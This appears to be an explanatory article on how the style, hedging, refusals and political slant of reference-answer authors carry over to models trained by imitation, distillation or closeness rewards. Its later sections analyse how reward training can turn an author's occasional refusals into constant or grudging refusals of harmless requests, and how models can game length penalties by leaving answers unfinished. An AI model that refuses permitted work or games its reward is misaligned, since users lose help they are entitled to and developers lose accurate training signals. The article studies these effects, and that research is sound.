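# How the author of reference answers passes its values to models trained to imitate them

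## What are reference answers, and who writes them?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of existing text. This gives the model knowledge and fluency but no settled way of answering a question, so developers then use a second phase, post-training, to turn it into an assistant. Much of post-training uses prompts paired with answers written in advance, called reference answers. The author of a reference answer may be a person, a group of people or another language model.

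*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical prompt and reference answer. The prompt asks for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference answer, written by a language model, has a title and a heading for each language, and under each heading a sentence giving the figure as approximately 6.1 billion. The author had to get the number right and use both languages. It didn't have to add headings, put English first when the prompt mentioned Ukrainian first, or repeat the figure in digits. A model trained on this answer is given all these features together, with nothing to mark which ones mattered.

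Over hundreds of thousands of answers, small choices like these add up to a style. Some of them affect more than formatting, such as how confident to sound, which requests to refuse, and which side of an argument to present first. It is hard to tell from existing experiments whether a model picks these up from its reference answers, because most of the relevant experiments trained a model to reproduce an author's answers, and few tested a model that is rewarded for coming close to them.

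### How a model learns from an author

The simplest way to train a model to imitate reference answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer gives the model a prompt and its reference answer, then adjusts the model to make each token of the answer more probable given everything before it. When the author of the answers is itself a model, this is called sequence distillation, with the author as the teacher and the model being trained as the student. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) stress that the student receives only finished text from the teacher.

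Logit distillation gives the student more to go on. Before each token, a teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the student trains to match the whole list. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity to minimise at each position as

−Σ q(a) log π(a)

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, π(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is smallest when the two lists agree. Suppose a teacher has got as far as "This treatment" and gives "may" a probability of 0.6, "can" 0.3 and "will" 0.1. A written answer shows the student one of those words. Logit distillation shows it all three numbers, and so hands over the teacher's degree of caution directly.

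In both cases the student trains on text it didn't write. In use, however, it has to continue from its own words, and no reference answer shows it how to continue after a mistake. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the answer and the teacher only scores its tokens. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the usual score as the logarithm of the teacher's probability for a token minus the logarithm of the student's. Training reinforces tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and suppresses the rest. *DIAL-OPD* (2026), which describes the method as a standard component of post-training, shows that the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A token with probability 0.8 under the teacher and 0.08 under the student gets the same score as one with 0.001 and 0.0001, although the teacher barely supports the second. Because the method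 uses no reference answers, the teacher's habits can reach the student only through the scores. The teacher must also divide text into tokens in the same way as the student, which tends to favour teachers from the student's own model family.

Reinforcement learning with a closeness reward uses the reference answer to score an answer the student writes itself. A program measures how similar the two answers are, and that similarity is the reward. Chang and colleagues used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared runs of words. They trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

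Many developers run reinforcement learning against a much shorter reference, such as the numerical answer to a mathematics problem. A checker looks for that number and ignores the wording around it, so the author's style has very little effect. That style becomes a problem when the checker compares whole answers.

The term "reference model" has two meanings. Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of its starting point. Engineers call the frozen copy of that starting point the "reference model", though it wrote none of the reference answers. Chang and colleagues use the same term for the models that did write their reference answers, which are authors in the sense used here.

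### What an answer needs and what its author chose

Take an invented prompt: "What does raising the minimum wage do, and should we raise ours?" One author writes:

> Low-paid workers take home more, which can lift some of their families out of poverty. Some employers may hire less. On balance I'd raise it.

Another writes:

> Some employers may hire fewer people or cut hours, while workers who keep their jobs earn more. Estimates of both effects vary a lot with the size of the rise and the local economy. Whether to raise it is a political judgement, and I'd rather leave that to you.

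Both answers are correct about the effects, and a marker whose list said "higher pay for some, possible job losses for others" would pass them both. But the first is chummy, while the second is dry, hedges more and declines half of the question. They also open with opposite effects, and a reader could guess from the order alone which author leans left. Tone, hedging, refusals and political slant are the four dispositions to follow from author to student. A disposition is a stable tendency in how somebody answers, so establishing one takes many answers from the same author.

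Real authors do differ this consistently. In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same 1,000 everyday prompts. A classifier trained on some of the answers identified the author of 82.1% of the rest, compared with about a third by guessing. A simpler classifier that used only characters, punctuation, formatting and length reached 76.3%. An author's answers are therefore recognisable even on mundane questions, but most of the difference seems to be in these surface features. The results don't show that the three models hold different values.

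The author's influence on a reference answer is easiest to measure in its length. Chang and colleagues had nine models write references for the same user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to judge, compared with 1.6 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some of the nine models, including Gemini, refused certain prompts. Chang and colleagues kept only the prompts that all nine answered validly, which reduced the set from 900 to 889. If a developer kept the other prompts, some reference answers would be refusals, and responses close to a refusal would then count as good.

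The distinction between required content and the author's choices does not hold for every question. Zhong (2026), in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, asked several models sensitive questions about China. On Taiwan, Claude Sonnet 4 called the island's status "complex and contested" and GPT-4o called it "a complex and sensitive issue". A version of Alibaba's Qwen that Zhong had fine-tuned on Claude's answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five attempts. A marker in Beijing and a marker in San Francisco would require different content in a correct answer. On questions like this, deciding what a correct answer must contain is already an author's choice, and probably the most consequential one.

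### Who the authors are

Stronger models write many of the reference answers now in use. Frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic also accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. If the accusation is true, Claude wrote training data that Anthropic never meant to supply.

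Companies seldom publish such data, so the clearest view comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that does. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents roughly 2.3 million fine-tuning examples for the institute's reasoning model. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote most of the mathematics and code. DeepSeek R1 answered the general chat prompts and about 90,000 safety prompts, which test whether a model handles dangerous requests properly. The institute then removed answers that mentioned other developers, as well as reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or "Chinese political values". So at least one developer treats answers as carrying their author's slant. Such a filter can catch a stated opinion, but it is hard to see what it would search for to catch a habit of caution.

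Nathan Lambert, who led the institute's earlier Tulu 3 project, doubts that the most powerful models are the usual teachers. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert (2026) writes that teachers are used mainly in the fine-tuning stage, with sets of around a million prompts, and reports that the best teacher is often a smaller and rather surprising model. He also expects distillation to matter less as laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning. That judgement is about performance, not about how much of a teacher's manner survives the later stages.

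People still write some references. No Robots, a set of 9,500 prompts with answers by expert workers, dates from 2023 and remains in use: Zhong took the human-written answers for the 2026 experiments from it. Most large collections mix the two kinds of author, and *Tulu 3* (2024) gives an unusually full account of one such mixture. The team kept an existing answer if a person or a frontier model had written it and had GPT-4o write most of the others. The whole comes to 939,344 examples, of which these are some of the parts whose authors are known:

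| Author | What the author answered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mathematics problems | 219,940 |
| GPT-4 | Real users' chat prompts (WildChat) | 100,000 |
| GPT-4o | Safety prompts (WildGuardMix) | 50,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Python exercises | 34,999 |
| Expert workers | General requests (No Robots) | 9,500 |
| Volunteers | General chat (OpenAssistant) | 7,132 |
| The Tulu 3 team | 24 fixed prompts, each repeated ten times | 240 |

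The share of references written by people depends heavily on which prompts are counted. No Robots makes up about 1% of the collection, but when Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 mostly writing-related prompts from it, people had written 45.2% of the references. A student trained on such data imitates several authors, and may learn its warmth from one and its refusals from another. The institute also changed authors between projects. For Olmo 3, it reused Tulu 3's safety prompts but replaced GPT-4o's answers with DeepSeek R1's. Comparing the two resulting models wouldn't isolate the effect of this change, because far too much else changed as well.

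### When the author is unknown

Answers labelled "human-written" may be partly the work of a language model, so a developer who pays for human judgement may get some of ChatGPT's instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They used recorded keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is an especially tempting task to hand to a model, and the estimate is weak evidence about carefully chosen experts. But models have improved a great deal since then. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that requesters have tried disabling copy and paste, showing prompts as images and telling workers not to use models. These measures reduce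 the practice but don't end it.

Some models name the wrong company when asked who made them, which hints that they were trained partly on answers from another company's model. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this "identity confusion", and *Just Ask* (2026) found it in 11 of 41 models. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) records that Moonshot's Kimi K3, given no instructions about its identity, called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July 2026. Three days later it no longer did so, presumably because Moonshot had patched it.

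Zhong's experiments are a good reason not to take this as confirmation of Anthropic's accusation, because what a model calls itself can be misleading about who wrote its reference answers. Zhong took the base version of Olmo 3, before any post-training, and fine-tuned copies of it on answers to the same 1,000 No Robots prompts by different authors, after removing examples that mentioned AI models or companies. The copy that trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, against 2.8% for the copy that trained on human answers. But the copy that trained on human answers called itself GPT 45.5% of the time, up from 25.6% before any fine-tuning, although no GPT model had written any of its references. A copy that trained on a full set of answers by GPT-5.5 showed little sign of it in what it called itself.

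Zhong's explanation is that the base model had already seen plenty of chatbot text in its first phase of training, including 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT, and had learned which name goes with which style, so fine-tuning on a style makes the model more likely to give the matching name. The experiments used one training run per condition and 22 identity questions, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the GPT result is large enough to cast doubt on any simple interpretation of Kimi's answers. Even a reliable answer would not narrow things down very far. When Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, they got the family right but not the version.

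## How does scoring closeness to a reference reward its author's habits?

Training with a closeness reward makes high-scoring answers more probable, whatever raised their scores. So an author's habit can spread to the model if answers that share it score higher on average than answers that don't. Whether they do depends on how the program measures similarity.

Developers use such rewards because exact checking covers too few questions. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that fixed rules could verify the answers to 60.3% of real exam questions in mathematics and 45.4% of those from a wide range of subjects. The other answers need more than a single term, so their author can choose how to word them.

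### Shared words

BLEU, the measure that Chang and colleagues used as a reward, has the formula

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

where pₙ is the share of the answer's runs of n words that also occur in the reference. The sum covers runs of one to four words, usually with equal weights wₙ. BP is a brevity penalty: it equals 1 if the answer's length c exceeds the reference's length r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. ROUGE, a measure from summarisation, works in the opposite direction and gives the share of the reference's runs that occur in the answer. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Su and colleagues tried a cruder reward, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number in either of them.

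None of these formulas gives important words more credit. Suppose the reference is "The drug may help some patients with migraine" and a model samples the three answers below. The score here is single-word F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. GRPO converts each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's average (0.746 here) and dividing by the group's standard deviation (0.081).

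| Sampled answer | Shared words | F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may help some patients | 6 | 0.857 | 1.37 |
| The drug helps patients with migraine | 5 | 0.714 | −0.39 |
| This drug does help patients with migraine | 5 | 0.667 | −0.98 |

Training reinforces the first answer and suppresses the other two. The hedged answer wins although it never mentions the illness.

This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the hedge, because the first answer also copies "help" and "some". Changing one word of the reference at a time isolates the effect. Replacing "may" with "will" gives an F1 of 0.875, and so does replacing "migraine" with "asthma", so losing the hedge lowers the score exactly as much as naming the wrong disease. BLEU penalizes the lost hedge more, giving the "will" sentence 0.66 and the "asthma" sentence 0.86 (with one added to every count, a common way to avoid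 zeros). Changing a word in the middle of a sentence breaks more of the longer runs of matching words than changing the last one, and "may" and "might" tend to come in the middle of English sentences.

In an answer of several hundred words, one hedge makes little difference to the F1 score. A verbal habit matters more because it recurs across references. Suppose the author uses the word "typically" in a share h of references, and the model can't predict which. Adding the word to an answer adds h to the expected number of shared words and 1 to the answer's length. If nothing else changes, this raises the expected score whenever h is more than half of the answer's current F1. For answers with an F1 of 0.4, adding "typically" to all of them would raise the expected score if the author used it in more than a fifth of references.

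Word overlap also rewards correct content. In the world-population example from Chang and colleagues, the better of two answers scored 0.18 and the other scored 0.10. The better answer scored higher partly because it contained the figure 6.1 and partly because it labelled its two languages as the reference did, and the formula credits both matches in the same way.

Chang and colleagues also measured how much a reference's author affects which answer BLEU scores higher. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and checked how often BLEU gave the preferred answer the higher score. With a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, it did so more than 72% of the time. With one by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it did so 60.9% of the time, worse than the 65.1% from always picking the longer answer. So changing the author alone must have changed which answer scored higher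 in at least a tenth of the pairs. Using several references improves agreement with people, but it doesn't cancel out the authors' habits, because BLEU counts a run of words as matched if it appears in any reference. An answer can earn credit for one author's opening and another's caveat.

### Similar meanings

Overlap measures also penalise good paraphrases. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Their alternative uses a language model to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the sentence around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. BERTScore then combines two averages:

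R = average, over the reference's tokens, of the best similarity with any token in the answer

P = average, over the answer's tokens, of the best similarity with any token in the reference

F = 2PR / (P + R)

BERTScore compares words by their vectors, so an answer that says "might" where the author said "may" loses very little. This makes the author's exact wording matter less, but the score may still reward the author's manner, since a cautious paraphrase of a cautious reference should score well. It is less clear how much changing "may" to "will" would lower the score. The two words occur in similar places in English sentences, and if their vectors are close, BERTScore would do little to preserve hedging.

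Zhang and colleagues include an optional weighting that happens to reduce the reward for matching an author's habits. It multiplies each token's contribution by −log(f), where f is the share of references that contain the token. If the author writes "may" in 60% of references and "migraine" in 1%, then "migraine" counts about nine times as much. A word that appears in every reference counts for almost nothing. However, the weighting applies to single tokens, so it would largely miss a habitual caveat that the author words differently each time.

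Some developers want a model to pick up the manner of its reference answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model to speak as film characters, using BERTScore similarity to reference lines as one of its GRPO rewards. Some of those lines come from the original scripts, but Gemini 3 Pro wrote others. A model that gets closer to Gemini's lines learns the character as Gemini writes it, and the reward can't separate the character's manner from Gemini's.

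### The model's own probabilities

Another group of rewards dispenses with an outside measure of similarity and uses the probability that the model itself gives to the reference. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, have the model write some reasoning and then an answer. A program removes the answer, puts the reference in its place and reads off the model's probability pᵢ for each of the reference's tokens. The reward is their average,

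r = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

for a reference of n tokens, minus the same average calculated without any reasoning. What remains is the amount by which the reasoning made the author's words more probable.

Yu and colleagues average the reference's token probabilities because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to synonyms. If the three tokens of a reference have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.537 to 0.550. With the average, one unusual word choice by the author can't ruin the reward for an otherwise good response. An earlier method, VeriFree, used the product and kept it stable by discarding references longer than about seven tokens, which leaves an author very little room for style.

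The RLPR formula leaves out the model's own answer, so two responses with identical reasoning earn the same reward even if one ends with a hedge and the other with a flat assertion. Training then reinforces each response as a whole. The author's manner can therefore reach the model only through the reasoning. If the reference says that a drug "may help", reasoning that ends by calling the evidence mixed will probably make the word "may" more likely, and so earn a higher reward than reasoning that reaches the same conclusion confidently.

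Style has much more room in Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), *OPERA*, which applies the idea to creative writing. There the program keeps the model's answer and calculates

L = log P(reference | prompt, reasoning, answer)

for every response in a group. One part of the reward is the share of the other responses that a response beats on L. The other part counts moments of reflection, marked by words such as "wait", that make the reference more probable. The method is meant to avoid the stylistic biases of judge models. But in a poem or a short story nearly every word is the author's choice, so it seems likely to bring in the stylistic bias of whoever wrote the reference.

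Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the answer in a more roundabout way. They sample several lines of reasoning, s₁ to s_M, and calculate

R(a) = Σ π(a|sⱼ) π(a*|sⱼ) / Σ π(a|sⱼ)

where a is the model's answer, a* is the reference and π is the model's probability. This is the average probability of the reference, with most weight on the lines of reasoning that tend to produce a. For a counting problem whose reference answer was 14, the answer 14 earned 0.752, 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned 0.00004.

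This reward can fail to favor the reference's wording. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the question is "Is quantum physics deterministic?" and the reference is "No". Suppose that, whenever its reasoning reaches the right conclusion, the model writes "No" 30% of the time and "Quantum physics is not deterministic" 70% of the time. Both answers then earn 0.3, the probability of "No", so the author's terseness gains no advantage. Although Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the probability of reproducing the reference exactly, their training update treats each reward as a fixed number, so two answers with equal rewards receive an equal push. Training would favor terseness only if some lines of reasoning led to short answers more often than others did.

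### A judge model

A developer can also give a judge model the prompt, the reference and the response, and ask whether the response matches the reference. Su and colleagues' judge outputs 1 or 0. Their binary reward is that digit, and their soft reward is in effect the probability the judge assigns to 1. A response can match under a judge despite differences in wording that would lower its BLEU score. Their judge receives only the last non-empty line of the response, so any caveat before that line has no effect on the reward.

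The reference still determines which answers match. In the minimum-wage example, one author ended with "I'd raise it" and the other left the decision to the user. Even a judge that compares conclusions accurately will fail each author's answer when the other's is the reference. The model would learn the first author's politics or the second's reticence, depending on which of them wrote the reference.

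The judge's own habits may also affect the score. *OPERA* points to evidence that judge models favour responses that resemble their own style, which is called self-enhancement bias. If one model both writes the references and judges the responses, a response that shares its habits could gain twice, once for resembling the reference and once for matching the judge's style. Su and colleagues found that the choice of judge made little difference on exam questions with expert-written references. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is complete) above 0.86. This result is reassuring about judging facts, but exam answers contain few opinions, and the same judges could still disagree about tone.

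### Checklists drawn from a reference

A checklist offers a way to keep an author's content and drop the rest. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, have a language model list the key points that an answer to the prompt must cover. For each point, the model then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference, and a program ignores the other 85% when it calculates the content reward:

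content reward = average over key points of LCS / max(k, k*)

Here k* and k are the numbers of keyword matches in the reference and in the answer, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both. The larger of k and k* goes in the denominator so that repeating keywords isn't rewarded. When the team instead rewarded the percentage of keywords present, the model padded its answers to include more of them.

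Style has a separate reward. The language model writes small programs that check properties such as length and formatting against the reference, and gives each program a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores. A developer who doesn't want the author's formatting can leave out the style score, but doing so lowered the average over five benchmarks from 31.1 to 28.3. Leaving out the content score instead lowered it to 18.1.

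Whether the score rewards a hedge depends on which words the language model picks. If it reduces the migraine sentence to "drug", "patients" and "migraine", then "The drug helps patients with migraine" scores 1 and the hedged answer that omits the illness scores 0.67, which reverses the earlier ranking. If it picks "may help", "some patients" and "migraine", the hedged answer still scores 0.67 but the direct one drops to 0.33. Jiang, Wang and colleagues say that the content reward implicitly captures tone.

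Even a checklist without tone reflects the author's choice of what matters. The first minimum-wage answer would produce an item about lifting families out of poverty, and the second an item about how much the estimates vary. A model that covers every item on one list could miss points on the other. The order of the arguments has less influence, because the formula compares the order of keywords only within each key point. The checklist therefore removes the slant that comes from putting one effect first, but not the slant that comes from omissions.

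Refusals can also become checklist items. The paper's example of a good answer with several requirements is a safe response that explains the risk, refuses the request, cites the relevant rule and offers an alternative. If an author refused a harmless request in this way, a checklist faithful to that answer would require a refusal. The quality filter might not remove that checklist, since it removes one only when the reference scores poorly on it. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the references and the checklists, so no second model checked the first one's priorities.

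### When occasional refusals become constant

A refusal replaces the whole answer, so the model faces something close to a choice between two options. Suppose an author refuses a share q of some set of prompts, and the model can't tell which ones. Let the average similarity be a between two refusals, b between two answers, and c between a refusal and an answer. A model that refuses earns qa + (1 − q)c on average, and a model that answers earns qc + (1 − q)b. Refusing therefore pays if

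q(a − c) > (1 − q)(b − c)

Let a be the average score of a refusal against a reference refusal, b that of an answer against a reference answer, c that of a mismatched pair, and q the share of prompts the author refuses. Refusals tend to be formulaic, so a is probably larger than b. With the invented values a = 0.60, b = 0.20 and c = 0.02, refusing scores higher than answering once q exceeds 0.18/0.76, or 24%. If the author refuses 30% of the prompts, refusing scores 0.194 on average and answering scores 0.146, so the model that maximises the reward refuses every time. The threshold would be 50% if a equalled b, so a minority habit can take over here because refusals resemble each other more than answers do.

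Supervised fine-tuning on the same references leads to a different result. As *TMS* (2026) explains, it fits the model's probabilities to the distribution of the supplied answers. When the model can't tell the prompts apart, the best fit is to refuse 30% of them, as the author did.

A judge model can lower the threshold further. Suppose it gives 1 when both texts refuse, 0 when only one does, and 1 to an answer that agrees with the reference. Then b is the model's chance of answering correctly, and refusing scores higher on average once q exceeds b/(1 + b). That threshold is 33% for questions the model gets right half the time and 9% for questions it gets right one time in ten, so on hard questions even an author who usually answers could teach a model to refuse.

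A KL penalty holds the model back. With a penalty of strength β, the policy (the model's probabilities for its possible answers) that maximises reward minus penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy and R(y) is the reward for answer y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof: setting the derivative of the objective to zero makes log π(y) equal to log π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, rewrite this for two competing answers. In the refusal example, their version becomes

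log odds of refusing = log odds at the start + (reward for refusing − reward for answering)/β

The table applies this to a model that refused 5% of the prompts before training. All the numbers are illustrative and follow from the invented similarities above.

| Author refuses | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering | Model refuses, β = 0.05 | Model refuses, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.136 | 0.164 | 3% | 0.3% |
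| 30% | 0.194 | 0.146 | 12% | 86% |
| 40% | 0.252 | 0.128 | 39% | over 99.9% |

With the weaker penalty, if the author's refusal rate rises from 20% to 30%, the model goes from almost never refusing to refusing most of the time. The reward can therefore erase an author's habit as well as exaggerate it. To match the author's 30%, β would have to be about 0.023, and nothing in the training procedure would lead a developer to choose that value.

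GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers start out equally probable and differ in reward by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up about 10⁴³ times as probable. This factor depends on the reward gap divided by β, so the scale of the similarity measure matters too. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, and Zhang and colleagues suggest stretching them to make them easier to read. Stretching doesn't change the ranking of answers, but making every gap five times as large has the same effect as dividing β by five.

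The same formula covers habits that don't affect the reward. If two answers earn equal rewards, their relative probability stays the same as in the starting model, at any β. So rewarding only a correct final number doesn't change style, at least in the idealised case where each answer's probability can change independently of the rest.

The penalty opposes the pull towards a single kind of answer but doesn't remove it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces that pull to the aim of maximising average reward, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. The model would then choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the 30% example, it would refuse 57% of the time, which is less extreme but still nearly twice the author's rate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network may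 be unable to represent the ideal policy. It predicts that a small β will then push the network towards ever fewer distinct outputs, which here might mean a single stock refusal.

These refusal figures assume that training uses the rewards without normalizing them. Standard GRPO divides them by their standard deviation within each prompt's group of answers, which changes the result a lot. Refusals score 0.58 higher than answers on a prompt the author refused, while answers score 0.18 higher than refusals on a prompt the author answered. After the division both gaps count the same, so refusing earns more reward on average only if the author refuses more than half the time.

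Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policy that GRPO settles on when there are two possible answers and groups of two. Suppose a model initially refuses 5% of the time and β is 0.04, which they give as the default in a widely used training library. Their formula then implies that the model will end up refusing 0.5% of the time if the reference author refuses 30% of the time, and 81% if the author refuses 60%. In practice, the threshold above which the habit grows would probably be somewhat below half, because answers also vary among themselves, which dilutes the smaller gap. Other training set-ups preserve the difference in size between the gaps. Su and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts, and some variants of GRPO omit the division. Whether a 30% refusal habit grows or vanishes can therefore depend on a scaling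 step unrelated to refusals.

Real models also have more than two options. An answer that opens with an apology and then helps a little might score 0.35 against refusals and 0.17 against answers. If the author refuses 30% of the time, it would average 0.224, more than always refusing or always answering, and the model would learn to give grudging answers. The author's refusals are also usually more predictable than this. If they follow a pattern the model can detect, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, the model scores highest by refusing those prompts and answering the rest.

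## What happened when models were trained on such rewards?

Several teams have trained language models with rewards for closeness to a reference answer, but nearly all measured the quality of the answers and not the manner or opinions the models had picked up. No one seems to have published an experiment that trained copies of one model on different authors' references with such a reward and then compared the copies' refusals or politics. The direct evidence consists of benchmark scores, counts of surface habits, and one customer-support project that rewarded its model for answering in the style of the company's staff.

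### Training on shared words

Chang and colleagues had each of their base models answer the 50,000 prompts they had drawn from Tulu 3. They scored the answers with BLEU against the existing references and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. They then trained the models with GRPO, sampling eight answers of at most 512 tokens for each prompt and using BLEU as the reward.

For comparison, they ran GRPO with random rewards and with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers without a reference. They also fine-tuned models on the same references. The Llama model could barely handle chat prompts, so they first fine-tuned it on all 50,000 examples. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

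| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, the first fine-tuning only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU is a usable reward. It came within about two and a half points of the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly beat it on Llama. But on the Qwen models, its advantage over fine-tuning disappeared when fine-tuning ran for the same number of steps.

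Jiang and colleagues reran BLEU as a baseline for their checklist reward, and it did worse than fine-tuning. On their benchmarks, the 3B Qwen model scored 23.8 with BLEU and 26.7 with fine-tuning, while the 7B model scored 31.6 with BLEU and 36.3 with fine-tuning. The choice of prompts may explain the disagreement with Chang and colleagues, since Jiang and colleagues sampled theirs at random. When Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on only 1,000 prompts, it scored 45.3 after training on the hardest ones, 40.7 after random ones and 33.4 after easy ones, which was slightly below its starting score. On an easy prompt, the model's answers already resemble the reference, so the differences that BLEU still rewards may be mostly in wording.

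Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar a model's answers were to GPT-4o-mini's reference answers on prompts it hadn't trained on. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector and compared the vectors. Over 1,000 prompts, the average similarity was 0.78 after training on the checklist reward and 0.76 after fine-tuning. So the checklist reward, which doesn't depend on most of the reference's words, brought the model about as close to GPT-4o-mini as word-by-word imitation did. However, an embedding model gives similar vectors to any two competent answers to the same question. Without a comparison to another author's answers, we can't tell how much of the 0.78 comes from GPT-4o-mini's manner and how much from the subject.

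The checklist reward didn't make the model repeat itself, either. Five of its answers to the same prompt shared about as many phrases as five from Qwen's official chat model. This comparison only measures wording, though, so it wouldn't detect a model that hedged every answer in different words.

### Changing the author

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues report the nearest thing to an author-swap experiment under a closeness reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B several times on the 1,000 hardest prompts, changing only the references.

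| Author of the references | Average length (tokens) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3's mixture of people and models | at most 512 each | 45.3 |
| Five sources at once | | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |

Apart from Gemini, the single models are within 1.7 points of each other, and a small Llama model did as well as DeepSeek-V3. Differences this small mean little, since the reward-model run's score changed by 1.8 points when Chang and colleagues cut its training set from 5,000 prompts to 1,000. They report a correlation of 0.34 between how well an author's references predict human preferences and how well the trained model scores, and call it moderately strong. With so few authors, it could easily be due to chance.

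Gemini's result is too large to dismiss, and the most obvious possible explanation is the length of its references. Chang and colleagues had already found that BLEU agrees less with human preferences as the gap in length between references and answers grows (a correlation of −0.78). They suggest that in long texts the unmatched phrases outweigh the informative ones.

The cap on answer length probably made things worse. Against a 670-token reference, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of a complete 300-token answer by 0.29, and that of an answer cut off at the 512-token cap by 0.73. Unless the extra text matches the reference very badly, the model scores higher by not finishing. Tulu 3's references didn't have this problem, because Chang and colleagues had removed every example with a response over 512 tokens. They credit the human-written answers for some of Tulu 3's lead, but the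 filter could also explain it.

The damage also varied by benchmark. The model trained with Gemini's references scored below the untrained model on two of the four benchmarks, MT-Bench and the older version of ArenaHard, but beat it by ten points on WildBench. Gemini's manner may suit some prompts and judges and not others, which an average score would not show.

Jiang and colleagues similarly replaced GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3-70B as the author of both references and checklists. The score fell from 31.1 to 28.9. Fine-tuning on the same two authors' answers gave almost the same drop, from 26.7 to 24.8 with 10,000 examples and from 30.5 to 28.3 with 100,000. So the choice of author affected quality about as much under the reward as under plain imitation.

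Neither team compared the dispositions of models trained with different authors' reference answers. Someone could do this without a new training method by giving the models in the table above a set of borderline requests and political questions, then checking whether each model's answers lean towards those of its own reference author.

### A habit the references did not contain

Any such comparison would need a control, because training can produce habits that the author doesn't have. After training on BLEU, the 3B Qwen model opened 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the 7B model 27.1%. The word opened few of the base models' answers, and it appears in under 1% of the Tulu 3 references. When trained with the reward model instead of BLEU, the same two models opened 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers with "Sure!" The Llama models developed neither habit.

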